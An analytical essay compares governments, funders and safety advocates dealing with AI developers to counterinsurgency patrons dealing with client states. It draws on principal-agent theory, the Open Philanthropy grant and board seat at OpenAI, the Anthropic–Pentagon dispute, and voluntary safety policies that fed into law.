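# Relying on AI Developers to Carry Out Safety Commitments: The Patron and Client Problem

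## What a patron and a client are, and how the comparison applies to AI developers

In the study of war, a patron is an outside power that supplies a government with money, weapons and advisers, and the government that receives them is its client. The United States has been the patron of many governments fighting insurgencies, including those of South Vietnam, El Salvador, Iraq and Afghanistan. In war after war, American officials came to see the client's conduct as a main obstacle to winning. They wanted the client to reduce corruption, promote on merit and set up a clear chain of command. Client leaders often agreed to all of this in meetings and then did little of it.

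Governments, funders and safety advocates have a similar problem when they rely on commercial AI developers to carry out safety commitments. They are the patrons in this comparison, and the developers are the clients. (A developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.) Testing a model before release takes time, securing it against theft costs money, and holding it back can drive customers to a rival. The patron wants the developer to do these things and cannot do them itself.

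### Why clients resist reform

Patron and client both want to defeat the insurgents, but the client also wants to stay in power and preserve the social and economic arrangements that benefit its main supporters. Walter Ladwig, in *What the Army's New COIN Manual Is Missing*, a critique of the US Army's counterinsurgency doctrine, argues that the usual reforms can therefore look more dangerous to a besieged government than the insurgency does. Byers (2018), in *The Forgotten Front (Book Review)*, a review of Ladwig's book on the subject, makes the weaker claim that the reforms may look just as threatening. Such a government uses patronage to reward the people who keep it in power, so a leader who ends patronage loses their support immediately, while any gain against the insurgents comes later, if at all.

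Promotion on merit is another example, from inside the army. Rachel Tecott Metz, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, points out in *The Cult of the Persuasive* (2023) that leaders may fear a coup more than they fear the enemy their army exists to fight. Such leaders promote loyal officers over able ones and put the best units under their own control. Iraq's leaders after 2003 even called units on their personal phones, bypassing the whole chain of command. Lower-ranking officers had their own reasons to resist, because some sold equipment on the black market and some kept "ghost soldiers" on the payroll, who existed only on paper and whose wages the commander could pocket.

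Ladwig adds that the client's leaders are pursuing their interests as they see them, which only partly overlap with the patron's, and that none of this makes them lazy, stupid or evil.

Colonel Bryce Denno was the senior American adviser to South Vietnam's I Corps. In his 1963 after-action report, which Ladwig quotes, he called the search for more leverage over the South Vietnamese "the single most important problem facing us there". Leverage here means the ability to change what the other party does by changing what it stands to gain or lose. Denno expected the same problem in any later counterinsurgency that the United States joined.

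An AI developer may sincerely want AI to be safe and still resist a particular safeguard, because it depends on its investors and customers roughly as a besieged government depends on its core supporters. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most capable AI systems, explains the problem in economic terms. Some of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, and the damage could exceed what the developer is able to pay. Without regulation, a developer that bears only part of the cost of an accident will tend to spend too little on preventing one.

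### The principal-agent problem

Economists call this a principal-agent relationship, in which a principal relies on an agent to do a job. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder wants sound wiring, but the builder wants to finish cheaply, and once the plaster is on, only the builder knows how good the wiring is. Biddle (2017), in *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations*, treats American military aid as a classic case, with the United States as principal and the aided ally as agent. The gap between the outcome the principal wants and the outcome it gets is the *agency loss*. Biddle argues that the more money the principal saves by delegating, the bigger this loss tends to be. Biddle, Macdonald and Baker (2018), in *Small Footprint, Small Payoff*, concluded that even the best achievable result of training and advising missions is modest, and that the United States reaches it only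 with intrusive and conditional policies, which it rarely adopts.

Part of the loss comes from hidden action, meaning conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe. Hidden action is one cause of *moral hazard*, the tendency of an agent to behave worse when it will not bear the consequences. Chinchilla (2021), writing on American advisers and their local partners, links moral hazard to the agent knowing more about its own behaviour than the principal does, which makes it hard for the principal to base rewards on that behaviour. Biddle adds that an agent who believes the principal's support is unshakable can shirk with less fear of a penalty, even when the principal can see what it is doing.

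It matters which of these two causes dominates because they need different remedies. A patron that can't see its client's misconduct needs inspectors, but if the problem is that misconduct goes unpunished, inspectors will only document it. Metz firmly concludes that lack of punishment was the main problem in the war cases. American advisers sat with partner units, saw the neglected training and the theft, and reported them, and senior partner leaders often defended these practices openly. Metz describes the advisers as more frustrated than fooled by such practices.

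That finding probably does not apply to AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers likely have significantly better information and expertise than regulators, and notes that some of this knowledge is tacit and hard to pass on even under a legal duty to share it. An adviser attached to a battalion can see which soldiers miss training, but an outsider cannot see a test that a developer ran last week on an unreleased model. So a patron of AI developers may face both causes at once.

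Support can also weaken a client's reason to reform. Ladwig cites William Odom, a former director of the US National Security Agency, who argued that military aid reduces a government's motivation to fight insurgents itself, and that economic aid removes the pressure to put its own finances in order. In the worst case, the patron falls into what the scholar Hilton Root calls the commitment trap. It dares not drop the client for fear of looking unreliable, and because the client knows this, the patron's threats stop working. Ladwig illustrates this with a March 1965 memo in which John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, weighted American aims in Vietnam: 70 per cent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keep the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to give the South Vietnamese a better and freer life. A patron with those priorities would find it very hard to walk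 away. A government that has staked its national standing on its own companies leading the world in AI would be in a similar position if it had to threaten one of them.

*Adverse selection* concerns who becomes the partner. In insurance, where the term comes from, the people most eager to buy a policy tend to be the most likely to claim on it. In security assistance, Metz notes, the most aid tends to go to the states with the weakest political and military institutions, whose leaders have the strongest reasons to misuse it. This is because, as Ladwig observes, well-run and honest governments rarely provoke insurgencies. The AI case differs because governments sign agreements with the leading developers, which are among the most capable organisations in the field. Their competence is seldom in doubt, so a patron has to worry instead about their willingness to carry out their commitments.

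### Four rungs of influence

Metz ranks four ways of influencing a partner from least to most forceful: teaching, persuasion, conditionality and direct command. An adviser can use several at once. Metz finds that American advisers rarely move on to the more forceful methods when the milder ones fail.

**Teaching** gives the partner information it lacks. It assumes that both sides want the same thing and that only knowledge is missing. The standard American example is the International Military Education and Training programme, which schools officers from partner countries. The US government could teach AI developers some things too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists what the government has and no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Government experts could help a developer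 work out whether its model would help someone build such a weapon. But the developers do much of the teaching. Pentagon contracts described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* have them supplying "risk forecasting" to the government, which means telling their patron what dangers their own future products may pose. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the idea behind this arrangement was dubious and had dangerous implications.

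**Persuasion** covers argument, setting an example, building personal trust, and *inducement*, which is support given without an explicit bargain in the hope that the partner will return the favour. American generals in Iraq relied on it almost exclusively. The AI counterpart is the voluntary agreement, such as the one OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2024 to share their models with the US AI Safety Institute for testing before and after release. A month later, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) said that the effectiveness of this voluntary commitment remained to be seen. Advocates also use persuasion, through what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game", in which people who worry about AI risk take jobs at the developers, do safety research, and try to move the company from within.

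**Conditionality** makes support depend on whether the partner carries out a named reform. During the Korean War, American advisers used their control over the South Korean army's supplies and their say over its appointments to get officers to follow their direction. Metz (2023), in *Why Security Assistance Often Fails*, credits this approach with almost full cooperation from the Korean leadership by 1952 and an effective army by the summer of 1953. Ladwig's case studies of the Philippines, Vietnam and El Salvador also suggest that conditionality works.

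In the clearest AI example, the patron was a government that wanted a safeguard removed. In July 2025 Anthropic became the first leading AI company with permission to run its models on classified US networks, according to Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon accepted the company's ban on using them for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked to renegotiate and demanded use for any lawful military purpose. Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its systems, and the Secretary of War declared the company a supply chain risk, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts. This is conditionality in Metz's sense, because the government made a specific demand, threatened a penalty and imposed it when the threat failed. Such a policy may also cause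 a form of adverse selection, because a buyer that contracts only with developers who accept any lawful use will, over time, fill its supplier list with those that set the fewest limits of their own.

**Direct command** replaces the partner's decision-makers with the patron's. Advisers hire and fire, control pay and run the training. South Korea is a partial example. In July 1950, President Syngman Rhee placed its forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur for the duration of the war, though Korean officers still led Korean units. No AI developer has come under such command. The closest case is a threat the Pentagon made in the same dispute. According to Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, the Pentagon said it might make Anthropic build models to its wishes by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry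 for national defence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the confrontation drew public attention to the question, long discussed by specialists, of when a government would decide that an AI company is too important to leave in private hands.

### The roles around an AI developer

| Patron | What it supplies | What it asks for | Why the client may resist |
|---|---|---|---|
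| Foreign power (the war case) | Money, weapons, advisers | Merit promotion, less corruption, economic reform | Reform weakens the supporters who keep the government in office |
| Government | Contracts, chip policy, permits, forbearance in enforcing the law | Testing before release, security against theft, published safety policies | Delay, cost and exposure of secrets while rivals keep releasing |
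| Funder | Investment and grants | Oversight, safety research, limits on risk | Other funders offer money on easier terms |
| Safety advocate | Skilled staff, research, public endorsement | Costly safeguards, restraint in building and releasing models | Advocates cannot make good the lost time or revenue |

A safety policy is a developer's published rules on which safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. Chip policy includes export controls, which can keep advanced processors away from a developer's foreign competitors. Forbearance is the least visible item in the table. An essay on the site of the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, describes antitrust enforcement against the largest AI-related platforms as conspicuously quiet, and lists this alongside large government contracts and faster permits for favoured infrastructure. The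 essay is openly hostile to these arrangements, but its list of what a government can give or withhold is still useful because most of these benefits never appear as payments.

What governments have obtained in return consists largely of promises. The main voluntary commitments include:

- July 2023: leading American developers made a set of safety commitments to the White House.
- May 2024: developers from several countries made a further set at the AI summit in Seoul.
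- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic signed the testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute that Haven describes.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several AI governance systems and ranks voluntary commitments as the weakest. Officials and executives agreed on the 2023 text without public deliberation or authority from the legislature, and developers revise their own safety policies unilaterally, which places this arrangement at persuasion on Metz's ladder.

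No published work appears to connect the counterinsurgency literature to the dealings between governments and AI developers, so the mapping in the table is an argument by analogy. Two related papers draw on the same economics as that literature. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies principal-agent theory and the law of agency to AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks, and treats the software itself as the agent whose conduct needs governing. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats unequal information as the central difficulty of regulating AI and models it mathematically. Neither paper deals with a patron that depends on a client it is also trying to reform.

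### Where the comparison breaks

The largest difference is that a government can make law for a company at home. Congress can pass a statute that binds OpenAI whether or not the company agrees, while the United States could advise, pay or threaten the government in Saigon but could not legislate for it. *From Principles to Rules* argues that policymakers should use this power rather than rely on self-regulation, partly because a democratic government ought to have a say in how companies develop and deploy something so consequential. RAND cautions, in a report on security at AI developers, that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness.

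Even so, the difference is smaller than it looks. A law gives the patron leverage but not the developer's knowledge, so the problem of hidden action remains. A government can also use its rule-making power to loosen a developer's limits. After the Anthropic dispute, federal officials were drafting procurement rules that would make every AI vendor grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. Only governments can legislate, and the power lies mainly with the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters. A European ministry dealing with a Californian company can regulate what the company sells in Europe, but has much less control over what it trains in California. Funders and advocacy groups can't legislate at all, so the war comparison fits them better than it fits the US government.

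Developers also compete with one another, and a client government faces no close equivalent. When one developer weakens its standards, others have a market incentive to follow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* predicts that this will weaken commitments over time, because rivals can undercut a developer that spends money on safety. The International AI Safety Report, in a passage quoted in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025), says competitive pressure may lead both companies and governments to give risk management a lower priority. Reform is therefore harder for any single developer than the war cases would suggest. But competition also gives the patron two options that the United States lacked in Vietnam. It can take its business to another developer, as the Pentagon was free to do, or it can impose the same requirement on all developers at once,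 so that no company covered by the requirement loses ground to the others by complying.

A leading AI developer also depends less on its patron for money than a government under siege, which may fall without its patron. The developer earns most of its income from businesses and consumers, and would survive the loss of any one public contract. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement with the Department of Defense was capped at $200 million, and the company takes in billions of dollars a year. This helps explain how Anthropic could refuse a demand from such a powerful customer.

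But a government patron probably has more leverage over a developer through what it can block or delay than through what it pays. The supply chain label ended a contract, but its effect on other buyers matters more, since any firm that sells to the Pentagon has a reason to avoid a supplier that carries the label. A government can also hold up permits for data centres or restrict access to chips. A funder or an advocate has little leverage of either kind, unless the developer needs its particular money, staff or endorsement.

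## The case for support and persuasion

A patron with little leverage can still help by combining persuasion with inducements such as money, research, skilled staff or advice. Some patrons choose this approach even when they could apply pressure, because they think pressure would achieve less.

Outsiders usually learn of a developer's decision after it has been made, while someone the developer trusts may hear of it in time to change it. Threats endanger that access, because a developer that expects to be punished for every fault it admits has good reason to admit fewer. Walking away may achieve nothing if no better partner exists. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, wanted to work closely with an organisation that was building towards transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best,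 and could name only one other possible candidate. The developer may also know better than the patron what is feasible, in which case some of its refusals are correct.

In the early 1980s, the leader of a team of military advisers in El Salvador learned of an atrocity in the Sonsonate area and thought he should pull his men out. An American lieutenant colonel who had served in Vietnam made the case for staying. He told the adviser that he could leave, "but then who's going to change how they act?"

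### Advisers in El Salvador

The adviser told this story to Chinchilla, who argues in her working paper *Advising War* that patrons can influence clients through personal ties. She interviewed one civilian policymaker and 28 American military advisers who had served in conflicts from Vietnam to Afghanistan between 1970 and 2018. She also used documents from the Carter and Reagan presidential libraries and the National Security Archive. Recent studies of these wars are mostly about how a patron can reward and punish its client. Chinchilla thinks these studies overlook what advisers do once they are living on the client's bases.

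In her account, an army accepts advisers because their training helps it fight better, and months of shared meals and hardship turn some of the officers they train into friends. The advisers then learn things their government could not get from satellites or visiting diplomats, and report them up their own chain of command. They can also change minds by appealing to an officer's own interest in winning. One adviser described raising his partner unit's abuses over drinks and trying to convince its commander that abuse "just makes more guerillas".

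How much an adviser learns depends on where he is posted. At the defence ministry he can report accurately on budgets, strategy and the attitudes of senior officers. At a brigade headquarters he gets a mostly accurate picture of the fighting and of how soldiers treat civilians, but only an adviser who goes into combat with a battalion sees these things for himself. In El Salvador the United States had advisers at the ministry and the brigades but barred them from combat operations, and under pressure from Congress it limited their number to 55. The advisers learned some of what they missed by talking after patrols to sergeants, who were treated badly by their own officers and were glad to find someone who would listen.

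The paper's purest example of personal influence comes from Liberia. After a coup in April 1980, the new rulers began executing members of the old government. Colonel Robert Gosney, who led the American military mission, told them to stop. A White House memo from that June credited him with ending the executions and said the country's leaders saw him as a "father/uncle figure". He was due to go home, but President Carter's National Security Council kept him in Liberia for a few more months because no replacement would have had the same relationships.

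The evidence from El Salvador is harder to interpret. Human rights abuses fell after 1983, and from 1984 advisers lived with the brigades for months at a time instead of moving between them. But by 1983 government forces had killed many guerrilla leaders and may simply have needed less repression. Abuses also rose again around the guerrilla offensive of 1989, which suggests the army's conduct depended at least partly on how threatened it felt. Chinchilla calls the record mixed and argues that it would have been worse without the advisers. She may be right, but her witnesses on this point are mainly the advisers, who would like to think their work mattered, and she interviewed no Salvadoran officers.

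Some of the advisers' successes also depended on threats. When one adviser's counterpart wanted to "go out and do terrible things", the adviser complained to his own superiors, who put pressure on the Salvadorans, and the army removed the man. Another adviser told officers that he would urge the US embassy not to give them more aid if they used artillery or aircraft against civilians. Chinchilla accepts that monitoring a client is of little use unless the patron will act on what it learns, and she presents advisers as a complement to rewards and penalties. Her study is therefore good evidence that personal ties help a patron who is also willing to use conditions, but much weaker evidence that they can replace conditions.

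Trust has a drawback too, because an adviser who reported every abuse would soon have had no friends on the base. Some therefore chose not to look closely at matters such as the treatment of prisoners. During the 1989 offensive, officers at some bases regarded their advisers as informers and asked them to leave, which supports the claim that threats lead clients to shut their patrons out.

In 1989 Salvadoran soldiers murdered a group of Jesuit priests, and Colonel Carlos Armando Aviles told his friend Major Eric Buckland who had done it. Washington needed this information to press for an investigation, but Buckland kept it to himself for several weeks because he felt that reporting it would betray a friend. Aviles would have told only a close friend, but the friendship did the United States little good because it also made Buckland reluctant to report what he had learned.

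A safety advocate who takes a job at an AI developer, or a funder who joins its board, faces the same choice about what to pass on. The choice may be harder for them because advisers in El Salvador had orders to report abuses, while employees and board members normally have a legal duty to keep the company's secrets.

### When the partner knows better

Persuasion also suits a patron that might be wrong. A partner that can refuse without penalty is freer to explain its reasons, and the patron may learn from them.

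In *Article Review 69*, a review of Ladwig's article on El Salvador, Ucko (2017) agrees that conditions produce more compliance than inducements, which the Reagan administration generally preferred. But he objects to the assumption that the patron knows what the client ought to do. In 1984 the US Agency for International Development pushed El Salvador's government to adopt austerity measures to develop the economy. The measures were very unpopular, but the government had little choice and complied, so the episode can count as a success for conditionality. Thousands of people then protested in the streets, and the economy grew by only 1 per cent between 1984 and 1989. The war was also damaging the economy, so austerity doesn't fully explain the slow growth. Still, Ucko is surely right that compliance is a poor measure of success if the advice was bad.

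He adds that a client may refuse because it knows the local balance of power and which reforms are politically possible. El Salvador's civilian leaders struggled to control their armed forces, which often ignored or undermined them. A president in that position might sincerely promise a reform he had no power to carry out, and punishing him for failing could weaken the person most willing to try. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if its head of safety agrees to a safeguard but the executives who control the release schedule do not.

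A more radical objection comes from Hazelton, in *Bullets Not Ballots*, a 2021 book on how governments defeat insurgencies. She argues that the reforms patrons ask for are not what wins these wars. In her account a government wins by doing three things:

- It makes deals with rival elites, such as warlords and regional leaders, who supply fighters and information.
- It uses force to cut off the insurgents' resources, often by controlling civilians.
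- It attacks the insurgents directly until they can no longer fight or no longer want to.

Hazelton bases this on five campaigns that others cite as victories for good government: Malaya, Greece, the Philippines, Oman and El Salvador. She finds that reform was limited in all five. She says she is not recommending these methods. But if she is right, a client that ignored American advice on corruption and elections may have judged its chances of survival better than its advisers did.

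Her book offers little support for persuasion, however. Like Ladwig, she traces resistance to reform to the interests of the people in power, which an adviser is unlikely to change through conversation, and she expects that resistance to continue. She also sees something like the commitment trap, so her argument counts against imposing reform as well as trying to persuade clients to adopt it.

In a war, reform is largely a means of keeping the government in power, so if the government can win without it, the patron still gets much of what it wanted. The main purpose of an AI developer's patron, however, is to prevent a catastrophe, and a developer can succeed commercially while neglecting that. Hazelton's argument would apply to AI only where a particular safeguard did little to reduce the risk.

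Ucko's point applies better to AI developers, because they know things about feasibility that outsiders don't. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, says the protection against theft described by RAND's Security Level 5 isn't currently possible. Williams and Freund report his claim in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. If he is right, a patron that made its support conditional on reaching that level would be demanding something no developer could deliver. But a developer also has reason to say a safeguard is impossible when it is merely expensive, and most patrons couldn't tell the difference.

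### A board seat at OpenAI

Karnofsky acted as a patron six years before the present wave of government agreements with developers. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, where he was executive director, published its reasons for recommending a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years. OpenAI was then a two-year-old non-profit. Karnofsky was to join its board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week.

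OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything. Open Philanthropy said openly that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and that the case for the grant depended on this. It hoped to play a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

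The funder had longer-term reasons for this. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought that nobody could plan well for events ten or more years away, but that a close relationship would let it respond to whatever happened. It expected the connection to make safety research more respectable and to improve career options for people who wanted to do it. Much of this looks right in hindsight. OpenAI became one of the most important AI developers, and a board seat would have been much harder to get once this was obvious.

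The grant came with almost no conditions. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself and knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it expected some to appear. It was also reassured that OpenAI had other large sources of money, because it disliked providing too much of any grantee's budget. That is a sensible rule for a charity, but it meant that a threat to stop funding OpenAI would have had little effect. Any influence Karnofsky had would come from his vote, arguments and relationships.

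The funder disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It listed its existing informal ties with OpenAI as an advantage because they would make communication easier. Chinchilla's advisers would have recognised both this advantage and the danger of such close ties.

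Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did or changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading groups, and how far the two still agreed about risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was "tangibly helping" it become one.

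These were good questions, and the public has never had proper answers to them. No review of the grant appears to have been published, though the funder may have carried one out privately. The funder seems to have made no further grant to OpenAI, but that could have several explanations. For example, OpenAI created a profit-seeking arm in 2019, before the three years were up, and could then raise far larger sums from investors.

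The remaining evidence is the recollection of people who were involved. Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that the seat had let his organisation help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time", but he gave no example of a decision it had changed. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

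Moskovitz, the funder's main donor, was similarly general. He said Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He wasn't sure what could legally be made public, and he pointed out that it is hard to show what any one board member changed. That is a fair point about any board, but it means outsiders can't tell whether Karnofsky's seat improved OpenAI's decisions.

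Moskovitz also answered the charge that the grant had helped to start a dangerous company. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would certainly still have started and would most likely have raised its next round of funding sooner. If the money made so little difference, that raises the question of what OpenAI wanted from the deal.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post written within weeks of the announcement, Hoffman (2017) suggested that OpenAI had received something other than money for the seat, most obviously an endorsement. He reasoned that the $30 million was too small to matter to OpenAI, since it was only about 3 per cent of the money OpenAI could eventually expect. Others had called the seat cheap for the same reason. By his count the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined, so anyone looking for a safe place to give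 or work would take it as a strong recommendation. He worried that if the same funder also supported most of the other safety organisations, and none of them criticised OpenAI, newcomers would see a consensus that did not exist.

One reader objected in the comments, asking what evidence there was that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, given its famous founders and its success in hiring. Another noted that a billion-dollar pledge is not the same as having the money, so $30 million might have mattered a good deal at the time. Hoffman replied that this raised a different problem, because if the money did matter, the funder was helping to expand an organisation that he believed was making AI more dangerous.

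Hoffman's dilemma is a good one, but it leaves out the possibility that the seat was worth a modest endorsement if it brought real influence over a developer's early decisions. Hoffman had no evidence that this influence would fail, and the funder, Open Philanthropy, later published none that it had worked. His concern about the endorsement was better supported, because Open Philanthropy had publicly praised OpenAI's leaders and let OpenAI's staff review the announcement before publication. This helped OpenAI's reputation immediately and visibly, while the benefit to safety was uncertain and private.

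One of the better arguments for building personal ties is that they can outlast a grant. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has announced that Christiano has joined its board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of that board, so he now has a more direct route to the company's safety decisions than he had as a researcher in 2017. His appointment shows that someone from that circle could still reach a position of influence years later. It is unclear whether the grant contributed to this, since he was already working at OpenAI when it was made.

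### From voluntary policies to law

The later influence of developers' voluntary safety policies is better evidence for persuasion. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar, and they say these policies served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for the most capable models are spelled out in a code of practice.

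If this account is right, voluntary commitments can matter even when developers are free to break them. One developer works out what a safety policy might contain, using knowledge that legislators lack. Other developers copy it, so the industry can hardly tell legislators that such a policy is impossible to write. Legislators can then pass laws that bind companies that would never have volunteered. A patron who had insisted on binding rules from the start might have waited longer and ended up with worse rules.

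Outside patrons' share of the credit is less clear. Anthropic wrote its own policy, and it had commercial reasons to want a reputation for safety. Still, people inside and outside the developers spent years arguing that such policies were needed, and they can reasonably claim some of the credit.

It also matters which parts the laws took over. The most demanding parts of Anthropic's original policy were strong security against theft and a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A duty to publish a policy and report on risks is much less demanding, because a company can meet it without delaying a product.

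Williams and Freund describe a specific overlap with the law only in reporting. They note that the risk reports Anthropic now publishes contain roughly the information that SB-53 requires in quarterly reports and that the European code expects in safety and security reports. They mention no law that includes the pause.

Anthropic's reasoning for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026 also suggests that legislators copied the reporting duties more fully than the duty to stop. Anthropic argued that some of its commitments made sense only if competitors matched them. That argument would have been weak if these laws already required every leading developer to pause in the same circumstances. This evidence is indirect, because a law could contain a weaker version of the duty, such as one that lets each developer decide whether a risk is acceptable.

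That success is smaller than the phrase "foundation for regulation" implies, but it is real. Anthropic could remove the pause from its policy by publishing a new version, but it must still produce the reports that California requires.

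## The case for conditions on support

A patron can also hold back its support until the client has carried out the reform. Much of the evidence that this works better than generosity comes from Walter Ladwig's research in American archives. *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, his 2016 article about El Salvador's civil war, found that tight conditions on aid were more likely to give the patron influence than large amounts of aid. His 2017 book extends the argument to the Philippines and South Vietnam.

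### Twenty-six disputes

Ladwig looked for cases where the client refused something the United States wanted. This is a sensible way to measure influence, because a client that already agreed would probably have acted anyway. He then traced how American officials tried to change the client's mind and whether they succeeded. He coded each attempt as either inducement or conditionality.

Ucko counts 16 of these episodes in the article, which covers El Salvador from 1979 to 1992. In *The forgotten front*, a review of the book, Fair (2019) counts 26 across all three countries.

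According to Byers, clients complied almost every time the United States attached conditions, and never when it offered inducements alone. In the Philippines, the United States used conditions throughout, and the government defeated the insurgents. In South Vietnam between 1955 and 1963, it relied mainly on inducements. It tried conditions only twice there and seemed to gain influence as a result, but then failed to keep them up.

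The amount of aid doesn't explain the difference. Ladwig (2009) gives the aid figures in 2007 dollars in *Assisting Counterinsurgents*, a conference paper that preceded the book. The Philippines received $271 million and had 64 American advisers in 1952, while South Vietnam received $634 million and had 21,000 advisers in 1963. South Vietnam faced somewhat more guerrillas, but its army was also more than four times as large as the Philippines'. Two countries can't settle the matter, but they are evidence against the idea that a patron can gain influence just by giving more.

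### Carter, Reagan and Bush in El Salvador

El Salvador is the most useful of the three cases because the United States changed its approach several times during the same war. In 1979, reform-minded junior officers who hoped to prevent a revolution like Nicaragua's overthrew the government and set up a civilian-led junta. Another faction then took control of the army, which was committed partly to reform and partly to repression.

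In Good Authority's interview *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), Ladwig says President Carter's administration then used conditions on aid to push for elections because it wanted to protect the reformers. Ladwig considers this fairly successful.

The Reagan administration thought reform was essential to stopping the insurgency in El Salvador, although after the 1980 election many Salvadorans had expected Reagan to forget about reform and give the army whatever it wanted. But the administration also believed that the United States should not berate an ally in public or threaten to withhold its aid. It switched to inducement, expecting that a more confident government would be readier to take advice.

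By 1983 the administration had to accept that this wasn't working. At the end of the year it secretly sent Vice President George H. W. Bush to El Salvador with an ultimatum on the reforms required for American aid to continue. Political reform followed, and in 1984 Salvadorans elected José Napoleón Duarte as president.

The White House and Congress were pleased with this and dropped most of their conditions. Reform then stopped and political violence increased again. After Bush became president in 1989, his administration restored conditions on aid, this time to get the government to negotiate with the guerrillas and prosecute those responsible for murdering the Jesuit priests. Ladwig found that compliance was fairly high, and the war ended in 1992.

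These shifts in American policy are better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the army, the economy and the insurgents' grievances stayed roughly the same throughout. But the advisers living with the brigades and the guerrillas' losses may also have contributed to the fall in killings after 1983. By the last round the Cold War was ending, which made Washington more willing to press its client and may have made the Salvadorans more willing to settle.

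It is easier to credit conditions with specific acts that the United States had demanded in advance. Ucko accepts that reluctant factions of the Salvadoran elite made concessions on land reform, the prosecution of death-squad leaders and entry into peace talks when military aid depended on it.

### What survives Ucko's criticism

Ucko finds Ladwig's conclusion convincing, even rather obvious, but he has several objections to the method. Only three of the 16 Salvadoran episodes are examples of inducement, and even if inducement worked half the time, three independent attempts would all fail about one time in eight. The episodes also weren't independent, because a threat Washington failed to carry out in one dispute made its threats less believable in the next.

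Ucko also doubts that each dispute had only two parties. Reagan's White House usually resisted the conditions that Congress wanted, so Salvadoran leaders heard two American policies at once. American officials also disagreed about how much compliance was enough. President Duarte, meanwhile, faced resistance from the Salvadoran legislature as well as the army. When the Salvadorans did change a policy, it is hard to tell who had responded to what.

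His last objection to the coding is that the United States used both strategies at once. In the final years of the war, it made military aid depend on human rights and peace talks but kept economic aid flowing so that the government could function. It had also arranged to restore military aid if the guerrillas misbehaved. When they shot down an American helicopter in 1991, the aid resumed, which encouraged the army to attack so hard that it endangered the talks. This would be difficult to code as either inducement or conditionality, because the same aid punished the guerrillas and rewarded the army.

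Despite all this, Ucko thinks a larger sample would probably have produced the same finding. He is probably right about the direction of the effect. South Vietnam adds more cases of inducement, which also failed, while conditions succeeded in the Philippines under a different client and American president.

The size of the effect is much less certain. American officials chose when to make threats, and presumably made them more often when they expected to win or were prepared to follow through. A patron that attached conditions to everything would probably succeed less often than the United States did in Ladwig's cases, where its record was near-perfect. Fair points out that Ladwig never identifies the full set of wars from which he picked his three. Selber, an American air force major who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, adds in the review *Hope and Hype* (2017) that all three were Cold War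 campaigns against leftists, with the United States as the patron. Selber would have liked to see how the Soviet Union fared with its Afghan clients.

A narrower claim remains. A client that depends heavily on one patron is more likely to carry out a reform it dislikes if the patron withholds specific aid until the client does so. This doesn't settle whether the reform is a good idea, and it has little bearing on clients with plenty of other support.

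### Conditions that are hard to evade

Ucko quotes Ladwig's rules for writing a good condition. The outcome should be as unambiguous as possible, with measures that are easy to apply and a clear deadline. The client must also believe that the patron means it.

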